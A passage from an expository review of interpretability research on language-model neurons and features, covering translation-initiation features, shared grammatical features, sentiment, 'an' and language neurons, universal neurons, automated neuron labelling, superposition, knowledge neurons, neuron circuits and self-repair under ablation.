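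They ran such experiments on about 900 held-out sentences per language. The next table shows the effect of amplifying feature 2291 in layer 12 or feature 3517 in layer 13. The first number is the COMET score and the second is the percentage of unfaithful outputs. A language model judged faithfulness. The unfaithful outputs included empty answers, repeated source text and text in an unexpected language.

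| Direction | Unchanged | Feature 2291 amplified | Feature 3517 amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 73.62 / 19.15% | 77.98 / 10.42% | 77.83 / 10.22% |
| English to Japanese | 44.80 / 30.76% | 47.62 / 17.89% | 47.95 / 20.36% |
| English to Russian | 54.36 / 29.46% | 55.59 / 16.37% | 57.20 / 19.26% |
| English to Arabic | 40.52 / 42.48% | 42.02 / 29.47% | 42.38 / 32.76% |

Both features helped in all four directions, although Wu and colleagues had found them using only English and Chinese. When they instead set the highly consistent features in layer 25 to zero, the share of unfaithful English-to-Chinese outputs rose by 48 percentage points and COMET fell by 8.5. Features with low consistency scores had little effect in either experiment.

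One possible explanation is that the model often introduces its translation with a phrase such as "Translation:" or "Chinese (Simplified):", and amplification made these openings more common. In Arabic, they rose from 46.4% to 77.1%. Each token influences those that follow, so after writing "Translation:", the model is more likely to continue with a translation than with a comment or a copy of the source.

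To test whether the mechanism carries over to other models, Wu and colleagues used it to choose training data. They reasoned that when a sentence barely activates the initiation features, the model fails to recognise the task, so the sentence is useful for training. They used the features of Gemma-2-2B to select 50,000 such examples for the larger Gemma-2-9B. After training on them, 0.60% of Gemma-2-9B's outputs were unfaithful, compared with 4.21% after training on random examples, and its COMET score was 86.48 instead of 85.36.

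For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the same selection gave no clear advantage. This is only weak evidence that Llama lacks the mechanism, because random examples had already reduced its unfaithful outputs to 0.20%, leaving almost no room for improvement. For a smaller Llama model, data selected with that model's own features worked better than random data. The researchers didn't amplify Gemma's features directly in the other models, so the features carried over to the larger Gemma only as a way to choose data.

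### Starting a translation and being able to translate

A feature that starts a task affects which task the model performs. Translating also requires understanding the source, knowing equivalent words and arranging them into a correct sentence. Amplifying such a feature can help only if the model has these abilities but doesn't use them. For example, in the Arabic results, many more outputs began like translations, but COMET rose by less than 2 points.

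For Chinese, the improvement could also have come entirely from getting the model to translate. The share of unfaithful outputs fell by 8.7 percentage points while COMET rose by 4.4. If each output that became faithful gained 50 COMET points, that would account for the whole rise without any improvement in the outputs that were already faithful. Separate scores for those outputs would settle the question, but Wu and colleagues don't report them.

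Brinton and colleagues offer some evidence about where the ability itself comes from. They suspect that a model reads the source into a shared set of features and then writes the target language from them, without a separate mechanism for each language pair. If so, its score for a pair should depend mainly on how well it handles each language:

BLEU ≈ overall average + source-language effect + target-language effect

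This formula explained 93% of the variation between language pairs in Llama-3.1-8B and 88% in Aya-23-8B. The target language mattered far more than the source. Part of the fit may come from BLEU, which can be systematically higher for some target languages. A model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions in each language, which doesn't involve BLEU, still explained 74% of the variation for Llama and 51% for Aya.

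A training experiment provides more direct support. The researchers trained two models on 100 million tokens, one on paired Xhosa and English sentences and the other on unpaired text that was 80% Xhosa and 20% English, French and German. The table shows BLEU scores for translation from Xhosa to English.

| Training text | Llama-3.1-8B | TinyAya-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.84 | 23.46 |
| Unpaired text | 24.81 | 26.64 |
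| Paired sentences | 24.88 | 27.80 |

Llama improved 99% as much when trained without translations as it did when trained on paired sentences, and TinyAya improved 73% as much. The models could already write English and translate between other languages, so apparently they mostly needed to get better at reading Xhosa. Both models may have seen many translations during pretraining, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn to translate without any. But it fits the earlier explanation for the gains that Gurgurov and colleagues achieved with ordinary text.

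### Grammatical features that languages share

If models translate through shared features, some of these should represent grammar, such as whether a noun is plural. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for such features in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They trained a sparse autoencoder on residual stream vectors from the middle of each model, and trained simple classifiers to recognise grammatical properties in 23 languages from the same vectors. They then estimated which of the autoencoder's features influenced each classifier most.

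For some properties, up to half of the 32 most influential features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. Removing every feature shared by at least two languages reduced the Llama classifiers' average accuracy to 61%, close to guessing. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%.

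The researchers then changed the grammar of translations between English, French, German and Turkish. For each grammatical property, such as tense, they read examples that activated the shared features and chose the feature that was easiest to interpret. While the model translated, they set this feature to a multiple of its highest normal activation at each new token. The single-neuron experiment on older translation systems also aimed to change tense, but here the feature was a direction in the state of a general model.

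Brinkmann and colleagues scored the result by running the finished translations, 64 per setting, back through the unchanged model and checking whether the classifier's answer had switched, for instance from singular to plural. Changing one feature was often enough to switch it, though not for every property, and the other grammatical properties usually stayed the same. This is good evidence that a shared feature can control one grammatical property of a translation without changing the others.

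The test sentences were short and artificial, such as "The parents near the cars were", and the classifier judged grammar, not the quality of the translation. When the researchers tried the method on ordinary sentences, it sometimes failed or produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly, and they had to tune the strength for each property and language.

The necessary activations were often far above normal, so it is unclear how much the model usually relies on these features. Brinkmann and colleagues also noticed that some features that strongly influenced a classifier had much less influence on the text.

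## How do these neurons compare with neurons for a word, a topic or a sentiment?

Researchers have also found neurons with simpler roles, such as responding to French text or making the word "an" more likely. The evidence for these neurons is often clearer than for style or translation neurons, because one neuron alone can have a measurable effect. But the largest effects of removing a neuron come from very small models, and many neurons that respond reliably to something make no difference when researchers remove them.

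### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. It was an LSTM, like the early translation systems, and had 4,096 units. They then trained a simple classifier on the network's final state to separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and noticed that the classifier relied mostly on one unit. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% when the classifier used all 4,096 units.

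The unit is part of the vector that the LSTM carries from step to step, not a feed-forward neuron, so it can keep a running estimate of the sentiment.

To test how the sentiment neuron affects writing, Radford and colleagues fixed its value at 1 or −1 while the network generated reviews. At 1 the network wrote lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it wrote complaints such as "A waste of time and money". Some of the negative reviews still contained praise, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The effect looks strong in the sample reviews, but these are the only evidence for it. The paper doesn't report how many generated reviews had the intended sentiment or compare the neuron with random ones.

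Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested whether a classifier needs the sentiment unit. When they deleted it from the classifier's inputs, accuracy on IMDB fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%, and accuracy on a set of shorter film reviews rose slightly. They also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 random units each, and most of these beat the sentiment unit on the shorter reviews. So many other units also carried information about sentiment. But they left the unit in the network itself, so the experiment doesn't show how the network would write without it.

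The network's final state also appears to depend heavily on the most recent words. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of every short review, the accuracy of a classifier that used all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%.

Retraining the network produced a sentiment unit again, but with the opposite sign. In more recent models, sentiment seems to depend less on one unit. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction in a model's activations captures most of it, and that a small number of attention heads and neurons are involved.

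### A neuron that predicts "an"

English speakers choose between "a" and "an" by the sound of the next word, but a language model has to write the article before that word. The blog post *we found an neuron in gpt 2* traces this choice in GPT-2 Large with a prompt about someone picking fruit from an apple tree. The model gave "an" a probability of 64%, but it preferred "a" when the prompt had a lemon tree instead.

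The researchers ran the lemon prompt and copied in activations from the apple prompt, one neuron at a time. Copying only neuron 892 in layer 31 recovered 50% of the difference between the scores of "an" and "a". Copying the whole layer recovered 49%, so the layer's other neurons made no net contribution.

The neuron works much like the one in the toy model at the start. Its output vector has a larger dot product with the stored vector for "an" than any other neuron's does. On about 10 million tokens of varied text, the model predicted "an" more often when the neuron was more active, and always predicted it at the highest activations.

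This is good evidence about what the neuron adds to the output, but the patching result comes from a single pair of prompts, and the post doesn't report what happens when the neuron is off. The neuron also supplies only the last step of a small skill, because something earlier in the network has to predict the word "apple". When the researchers looked for what activates the neuron, no single layer stood out. Other neurons with a similar output are less specific. For example, one neuron favours both "though" and "however".

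### Neurons for French, German and computer code

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched for neurons that respond to a whole context, such as a language. They trained classifiers limited to one or a few neurons to detect more than 100 properties of text. The neurons came from seven models in the open Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

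Researchers have found single neurons that are active almost only on French text, on code in the programming language Go, or on US patents. The Go neuron is active on the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages. The French neuron also responds to French names in other texts, so its label is only approximately right.

In the smallest model, zeroing one French neuron raised prediction error on French by 8% and left other kinds of text nearly unaffected. In the largest model, zeroing one neuron raised the error by only 0.2%. The smallest model has about 12,000 neurons and the largest about 524,000, so a larger model probably has more ways to represent the same thing.

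Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues studied a German neuron in the smallest Pythia model more closely in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023). They removed the neuron's signal by replacing its activation with its average on English text, and the prediction error on German rose by more than 10%.

The German neuron's output vector directly makes common German words more likely. Its activation also allows later neurons to continue common German phrases. These later neurons respond to the beginning of a phrase, but only if the German neuron is active too. On 189 three-token phrases, removing the German neuron's signal more than doubled the error. Quirke and colleagues chose these phrases because they depend on the neuron, so the figure doesn't apply to German phrases in general.

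They also found 229 neurons that distinguished German from English well at some point in training. Most had no noticeable effect on the model's predictions when the researchers removed them individually, and many were good detectors only briefly. Studies of language and style that select thousands of neurons by their activations may therefore include many that respond to the language or style but have little effect on the model's predictions, and only a few that affect them more.

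### Word detectors that work against their own word

The simplest neurons respond to a single word. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for them in OPT, a family of models from Meta with up to 66 billion parameters. OPT's neurons are either active or exactly zero, which makes the search easy. A neuron counts as a token detector if it passes two tests:

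1. It is active at least 95% of the time that one of its tokens appears.
2. One to five such tokens account for at least 95% of its activity.

The largest model has 5,351 of these detectors, all in the first half of its layers. The tokens that activate a detector are usually variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". Voita and colleagues also found detectors for phrases of two or three tokens.

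More than 80% of the token detectors push the residual stream away from the word that activates them. The "school" detector lowers the score of "school" and raises the scores of "girl", "boy" and "district", which could plausibly come next. Voita and colleagues suggest that the model is removing the current word to make room for the next one. They studied only activations and weights, so they did not measure what the model loses when a detector is turned off.

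This also matters for the word lists that Wang and colleagues compiled for skill neurons, because a neuron that detects negative words might make those same words less likely.

### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 Medium trained from different random starts, using a method similar to the one Bau and colleagues applied to translation systems. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens and found each neuron's best match in every other copy:

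excess correlation = average over the other copies of (best match − best match after mixing)

"Mixing" replaces the other copy's neurons with random weighted combinations of the neurons in the same layer. It shows how well a neuron would match by chance if individual neurons had no special role. If a neuron's best matches average 0.8 before mixing and 0.2 after, its excess correlation is 0.6.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one copy (1.3%) scored above 0.5, the threshold for calling a neuron universal. The share was also 1.3% in a small Pythia model, and 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. Universal neurons mostly have recognisable roles. Many respond to one word or to a word's position. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responds to the letter and to tokens beginning with it. Others respond to grammar or to topics, such as places in Canada.

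In later layers, the output vectors of nearly all universal neurons have a clear effect on the scores of words in the vocabulary. One neuron raises the scores of years between 1700 and 2050. Other neurons lower the scores of a group of words, and such neurons become much more common at the very end of the network. One that lowers the scores of years is most active when a year comes next. Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons correct the overconfidence of other neurons.

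Some universal neurons don't represent any topic. One in the last layer makes the model less certain about the next word but hardly changes which words it ranks highest. When researchers raised this neuron's activation by hand, the model's probabilities became more even, while the correct word mostly kept its rank. They compared the neuron with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Another neuron makes an attention head attend to the first token of the text, which effectively turns the head off.

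In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), about 5.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 Small were universal late in training, and over 80% of those found at one stage were still universal at the next. Zeroing all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially. Zeroing all the other neurons reportedly changed the predictions very little, which is hard to believe because those make up about 94% of the model's neurons. Comparing the universal neurons with random sets of the same size would be easier to interpret.

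### Can a language model label every neuron?

Researchers can inspect only a few neurons by hand, so they have automated the work. According to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), Bills and colleagues began this in 2023 by having GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 XL from the texts that activated each one most. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, did the same for all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

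1. They collected the excerpts on which a neuron had its most positive and most negative activations.
2. A language model proposed 25 descriptions of what the excerpts had in common.
3. A second model read each description and predicted the neuron's activation at every token of new excerpts.
4. They kept the description whose predictions correlated best with the real activations.

The average correlation was 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by people. Labelling the whole model would cost roughly $21,000, or about 4.6 cents per neuron. The proposals varied greatly in quality. For one neuron, five proposals scored between 0.01 and 0.86, and the best one identified word fragments such as "ab" and "stab".

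A correlation of 0.61 accounts for only 37% of the variation in activation. The neuron was also highly active on most of the test excerpts, and Choi and colleagues note that neurons can affect a behaviour at lower activations. A neuron could therefore contribute to translation at moderate activations even if its label doesn't refer to translation. In the 2023 search by Gurnee and colleagues, one neuron detected the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activity. Most of the rest came from section headings.

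Newer methods are meant to describe more of what a neuron does. *ADAG* (2026) uses a language model to write separate descriptions of the text that activates a neuron and the continuations the neuron contributes to. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits the description of a polysemantic neuron, which responds to unrelated things, into several independent conditions. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to describe their own internal features. This generally worked better than training a different model to describe them, even a more capable one.

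Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split up the neuron itself, using only its weights. They look for directions close to the neuron's weight vector that strongly affect a few words and have little effect on most others, and they call these directions channels. To check the channels, they had a language model write 40 texts that fit a channel's description and 40 that didn't. For 71% of the channels in one middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the neuron was significantly more active on the matching texts. The rate was 49% for the best method based on sparse autoencoders and 25% for a random baseline.

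Removing one channel disabled part of a neuron's behaviour but left the rest largely intact. A neuron labelled "formal language" may likewise combine several narrower roles, only some of which matter for rewriting a text.

### Simple and skill neurons side by side

The first six rows of the table cover simple neurons and the rest cover skills. A dash means the studies discussed here report no such result.

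| Neurons | Number | Selectivity | Effect of removal | Effect of amplifying or setting | Random control | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment unit | 1 | Classifies 92% of film reviews correctly | Under 1 point, as a classifier input | Changes the sentiment of generated reviews | None for setting | Reappears after retraining |
| "an" neuron | 1 | Active before "an" | — | Restoring it recovers 50% of a score difference | Other neurons in its layer | — |
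| French neuron | 1 | French text and names | Error on French up 8% in a small model | — | — | Similar neurons in larger models |
| German neuron | 1 | F1 score of 0.97 | Error on German up more than 10% | — | Most other German detectors had no effect | — |
| Word detectors | 5,351 | One to five tokens each | — | — | — | More in larger models |
| Universal neurons | 1,253 | Words, positions, grammar, topics | Large change in predictions | One makes the model less certain | 20 neurons, for that one | Yes, by definition |
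| Classifying reviews, Wang and colleagues | 1 | Predicts 92% of labels | Accuracy falls with noise in top-ranked groups | — | Much smaller effect | Similar neurons in T5 |
| Style transfer, Lai and colleagues | Hundreds or thousands | Highly active in only one of two styles | Up to 14 points less accuracy when rewriting into that style | — | None | Full method also works in a 70B model |
| Distant tone, Chawla and Dhiman | 1 | Guarded or eager replies | — | Rating up from 1.17 to 2.92 | 1.50 to 1.83 | — |
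| Story writing, Liu and colleagues | 4,157 | Correlates with story-likeness | Ratings fall by 0.39 to 0.78 | — | Less than 0.1 | — |
| Output language, Tang and colleagues | 836 to 6,154 per language | One or two languages | Ratings fall by 26% to 43% | Indonesian answers in the right language rise from 40% to 99% | Little effect | Similar neurons in several models |
| Moving between languages, Tezuka and Inoue | 1,000 per type and language | Often weak | Lower accuracy, wrong language or gibberish | — | Little effect | Similar neurons in three models |
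| Tense in translation, Bau and colleagues | 1 | Verb tense | — | Desired tense in 67% or 49% of cases | None | Best matches correlate at 0.18 to 0.69 |

The effects are on different scales, so the rows don't rank the neurons by importance. The number of neurons is easier to compare. Researchers could test most of the simple cases by changing one neuron, while most of the skill results depend on changing hundreds or thousands together. The two skill results in which researchers set a single neuron by hand concern a tone and a verb tense, which are closer to a sentiment than to the ability to rewrite or translate.

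The evidence that neurons recur across models is also weaker for style and language neurons. A universal neuron has a close match in every separately trained copy of a model. Studies of style and language neurons usually show only that the same search finds neurons of the same kind in another model, and the search would find such neurons almost regardless of how the models work.

### Combinations of detectors, or neurons for the task itself?

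One explanation for the difference is that a set of "skill" neurons is a collection of simple detectors. A set that seems to translate into French might contain a French neuron, neurons for French phrases and neurons for formal words. If so, switching off the set should make French less likely in any task, including free conversation. Amplifying it should produce French text, but not necessarily a translation.

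Alternatively, some neurons may represent the task of translation itself. If so, they should be active whenever a prompt asks for a translation, whatever the languages. Switching them off should damage translation in every direction but leave the model able to write fluently in each language.

Most of the results for style and language fit the first explanation better. These include the style ablations and the two weaker models that Kojima and colleagues steered towards German without making them translate. However, researchers selected these neurons using ordinary text, and this method will find detectors even if the model also has neurons for the task.

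The German neuron and the phrase neurons that depend on it show how detectors could combine into something more complex. Ablating a set of neurons could therefore cause a large drop even if every neuron in the set is a detector.

Such a combination can be hard to recognise. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of detecting athletes. If a model had a separate neuron for each sport, only one would be active for each athlete, which is easy to check. But a model could also detect living female footballers with three neurons, one for being alive, one for being female and one for football. All three would be active together, just as they would be if each carried part of a single concept.

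A few results are consistent with neurons that represent a task. The neurons that change the model's certainty or turn off an attention head show that a neuron can carry out an operation without representing a topic, though these operations are simple and useful for almost any text. The 12 neurons in Yavuz's capital-city experiment had nearly the same activation for every question, as we would expect if they signalled the type of question, but they might equally have responded to the word "capital" or to the multiple-choice format.

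The closest evidence comes from Arora, Wu and colleagues' *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which studies Llama 3.1 8B. They first examined subject–verb agreement, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average activations. About 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. They counted a neuron separately at each token, so the number of different neurons may be smaller. This small set could still be made up of detectors for singular and plural nouns and neurons that favour "is" or "are".

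Another experiment used questions that require two steps, from a city to its state and from the state to its capital. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate step, and changing them changed the model's answer. These neurons may perform the step from city to state, or they may detect a particular state, such as Texas, after other parts of the model have computed it. Checking whether they also activate when the prompt names the state would help to distinguish these possibilities. An equivalent test for translation would compare prompts that ask the model to translate a sentence into French, copy a French sentence or continue a French story. Among these prompts, a neuron for translation should be active only for the first, but it should also be active for translation into other languages.

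## Is the single neuron the right unit for describing a skill?

Claims about skill neurons usually assume that each neuron has one role. A theoretical reason to doubt this is that a model may have to represent many more things than it has neurons. Two well-known studies also found that neurons that seemed to stand for a concept or a fact had less clear-cut roles. In 2026, however, Arora and colleagues showed that neurons are a good unit for tracing how a model reaches an answer, as long as researchers follow a few hundred of them instead of one.

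### Three features in two neurons

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues used small networks to study superposition, their term for storing more features than there are neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French, and the network represents it as a pattern of activations across neurons.

Suppose a model has two neurons to represent three features: French, legal language and recipes. It can assign them the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activations by the matching entries of the feature's pattern, adds the products and replaces a negative result with zero.

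| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | "French" reading | "Legal" reading | "Recipe" reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French story | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| English contract | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| English recipe | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| French contract | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| English contract, neuron 2 off | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| English contract, neuron 1 off | 0 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

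The readings are perfect when a text has only one of the features. A French contract has two, and each reading drops to half because the patterns interfere. If a text had all three, the patterns would cancel out completely. Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most texts.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important ones. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger networks have room for more features, since the number of directions that barely interfere with one another can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. But Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results apply to real networks.

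Superposition makes neurons polysemantic. In the table, neuron 2 responds to both contracts and recipes. Someone who tested it only on contracts and French stories would probably call it a legal neuron. Switching it off would seem to confirm the label, because the "legal" reading would fall from 1 to 0.25, but the reading for recipes would fall just as much. Switching off neuron 1 would erase the French story's reading entirely and leave most of the contract's.

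A skill search that ranks neurons by activation can make the same mistake. It can also fail to distinguish two styles that use the same neurons in different patterns, which may be one reason Lai and colleagues found so much overlap between opposing styles.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a model uses superposition. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a mathematical result that random starting weights can produce such neurons even when neurons outnumber features. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions that overlap less with others. If so, a model is more likely to have a dedicated neuron for French than for an unusual literary technique.

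### One neuron with several apparent meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how easily people can misread a neuron. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four data sets through BERT, a language model from 2018, and looked at the ten sentences in each data set that most activated a neuron. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to those about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and its top sentences from novels were about characters taking objects out of pockets and bags.

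Other neurons also had multiple patterns. The researchers examined 25 neurons and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns for each. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions (arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons), and 14% of random sets of sentences. Finding a pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron is a special unit.

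Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. Each data set occupies its own region of the model's state, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction come from a different region for each data set. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the top ten sentences often have something in common even if the neuron doesn't represent it. And some annotators found patterns much more readily than others.

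The study also found some consistent meanings. For 915 common words, it tested whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs within a single data set but only 1.9% in all four, which is still far more than chance would produce.

These "neurons" are the 768 entries of BERT's final vector for a sentence, not feed-forward neurons. According to Elhage and colleagues, the difference matters because a feed-forward layer applies a function such as Swish to each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with neurons. No such function acts on each entry of a vector like BERT's, so there is less reason to expect each entry to have a meaning of its own.

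*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons tied to a particular next word are also less prone to the illusion. It found that the top examples for such neurons came from at least two different kinds of text. The "an" neuron in GPT-2 is one of these neurons, but a neuron for politeness or translation would not be.

The illusion is a serious concern for style neurons because Lai and colleagues used only one data set for each pair of styles. A "formal" neuron identified using a collection of rewritten online messages might not respond to a formal speech. The evidence is better for language-specific neurons. Tang and colleagues selected theirs using Wikipedia text, but the neurons also changed the language of answers to open-ended questions.

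### Do knowledge neurons contain knowledge?

In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed that a model stores a fact, such as the capital of Canada, in two to five "knowledge neurons". Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, used the same search method on a point of grammar, whether a noun takes "this/that" or "these/those". They found two neurons in BERT, one for singular and one for plural. The search picked out the plural neuron for every combination of a noun with "these" or "those".

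When the researchers set the plural neuron to zero, "these" and "those" became less probable, and so did "two", "both" and "several", which they had not used in the search. The probability of "scattered" also fell, although the word doesn't require a plural noun ("scattered rioting" is grammatical). "Scattered" occurs more often with plural nouns, so the neuron seems to reflect which words tend to appear together, not the grammatical rule for number.

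Suppressing the neurons also had little effect on the model's choice between the right and wrong word, changing it in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite results from other researchers that range from 1.7% to 47.9%, depending on the model and data set.

Niu and colleagues then tested ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing a feed-forward layer's weights. It succeeded on at least 96% of the statements it edited, but the changes didn't carry over well to related statements. After an edit made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", not knowledge.

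The failed edits are good evidence that changing one phrase is not the same as changing a belief. They are weaker evidence about single neurons, because ROME edits a whole layer's weights. The 5.2% figure is also ambiguous, since other neurons may carry the same information. Still, the tests would suit skill neurons well. A neuron that affects translation when the prompt is "Translate into French" should have the same effect when the prompt is "How would you put this in French?", and a neuron for politeness should affect polite sentences that don't contain "please".

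### Tracing a circuit through neurons

Many researchers doubted that single neurons were the right unit and used sparse autoencoder features instead. Arora and colleagues point out that the usual comparison between the two was unfair. Earlier studies had often compared the features with the entries of the vector a feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream. Those entries mix the contributions of all the layer's neurons, so Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations.

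Their main test was the subject–verb agreement task mentioned earlier, with Llama 3.1 8B and sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" and not "has". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and tested the results on 40 new pairs. To find the important neurons, they gave each one a score:

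score = (activation in the original − activation in the altered sentence) × gradient

Here the gradient measures changes in the gap between the scores of the right and wrong verbs. It can vary a lot between the two activations, so an older method, integrated gradients, averages it over several intermediate values, ten in this case. The newer method, RelP, needs only one calculation. It treats the attention pattern, the rescaling of the residual stream and the Swish multiplier as fixed numbers, so most of the model becomes a simple sum.

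One multiplication remains, between a gated neuron's two inputs. If the inputs are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but ordinary gradients credit each input with the full 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves the gradient at this point, so each input gets 3 and the credits add up to 6.

With only the top-scoring neurons working normally and the rest fixed at their averages, Arora and colleagues measured how much of the model's behaviour survived:

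faithfulness = (circuit's gap − gap with all neurons fixed) / (whole model's gap − gap with all neurons fixed)

For example, if the gap between the verbs' scores is 4 in the whole model, 0 with all neurons fixed and 3.8 with only the circuit working, faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also did the reverse, fixing the circuit and leaving the other neurons alone. The same formula should then give a result near 0. If it doesn't, neurons outside the circuit can also produce the gap.

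With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries that gave similar results, but somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. With RelP, this difference from autoencoder features disappeared. The circuit of about 200 neurons mentioned earlier gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Experiments with two Gemma 2 models also found neurons competitive with autoencoder features. Neurons are also more practical, because an autoencoder has to be trained separately and only approximates the model's state.

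### Why doesn't a small circuit have a single carrier?

Two hundred neurons are less than 0.05% of the model's total, but the result applies to them as a group, with the attention heads still working. The neurons in the circuit also seem to do different things, and none of them performs agreement alone. In the sentence about the secretaries, neurons in the middle layers respond at the subject and the following word, and mostly reflect whether the subject is plural. At "cars", where the model predicts the verb, neurons in the last layers favour singular or plural verb forms.

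The circuit for "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" has a similar structure. Tracing it in the instruction-tuned version of Llama produced 257 neurons, and Arora and colleagues picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful. They sorted these into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", and multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor. Doing this to five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

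Changing only the activation of neuron 8079 in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. The neuron affects what kind of answer the model gives, much as translation initiation features affect whether it translates. Other parts of the model still have to determine that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital is Austin.

In the experiment closest to translation, Arora and colleagues used prompts asking for the opposites of six words, such as "hot" and "big", in nine languages. Hundreds of neurons strongly reflected the language of the prompt, and tens reflected the word or its general meaning, such as temperature. They found no single neuron that controlled the output language, and none that represented "opposite" in every prompt.

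Their work on addition also shows how a neuron's label can hide its role. One neuron's automatic description concerns the word "and" before lists, so a search of the labels for "addition" would have missed it. Yet in 10,000 addition problems, the neuron's contribution separated sums ending in 1 from all other sums almost perfectly.

### Why switching a neuron off can understate its role

The rest of a model can partly make up for a missing component. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this by giving a model with 7 billion parameters 1,209 factual prompts and replacing the output of one layer at a time with its output from other prompts. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more to the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, lowered it less. For layers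 in the middle of the network, these changes together restored most of the lost score.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example of how ablation can understate a component's importance. One component adds 1 to the right word's score, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. When the first component is ablated, the second has nothing to respond to and subtracts nothing, so the score falls by only 0.3, less than a third of what the first component added.

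Rushing and Nanda looked for such compensation on ordinary text by removing single attention heads. The compensation was often incomplete, varied widely from word to word, and sometimes exceeded the original loss. Part of it arose because the model rescales the residual stream before it computes word scores, so removing one contribution can make the others larger. They estimate that this rescaling made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. Individual neurons also contributed. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's effect in over 40% of the cases they examined.

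They thought a single explanation unlikely, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose one. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and gradually changed the signal from the neurons that mattered most. For later neurons and similar units, the contribution to the right answer followed a straight line:

contribution = own part + slope × signal

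The signal is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when the neuron has its value for the opposite answer. A unit with an own part of 0 and a slope of −0.7 subtracts 0.7 in the normal model and nothing once the signal is gone. These are the numbers in Rushing and Nanda's example. No backup has switched on, because the unit was already working against the signal and only stopped when the signal disappeared.

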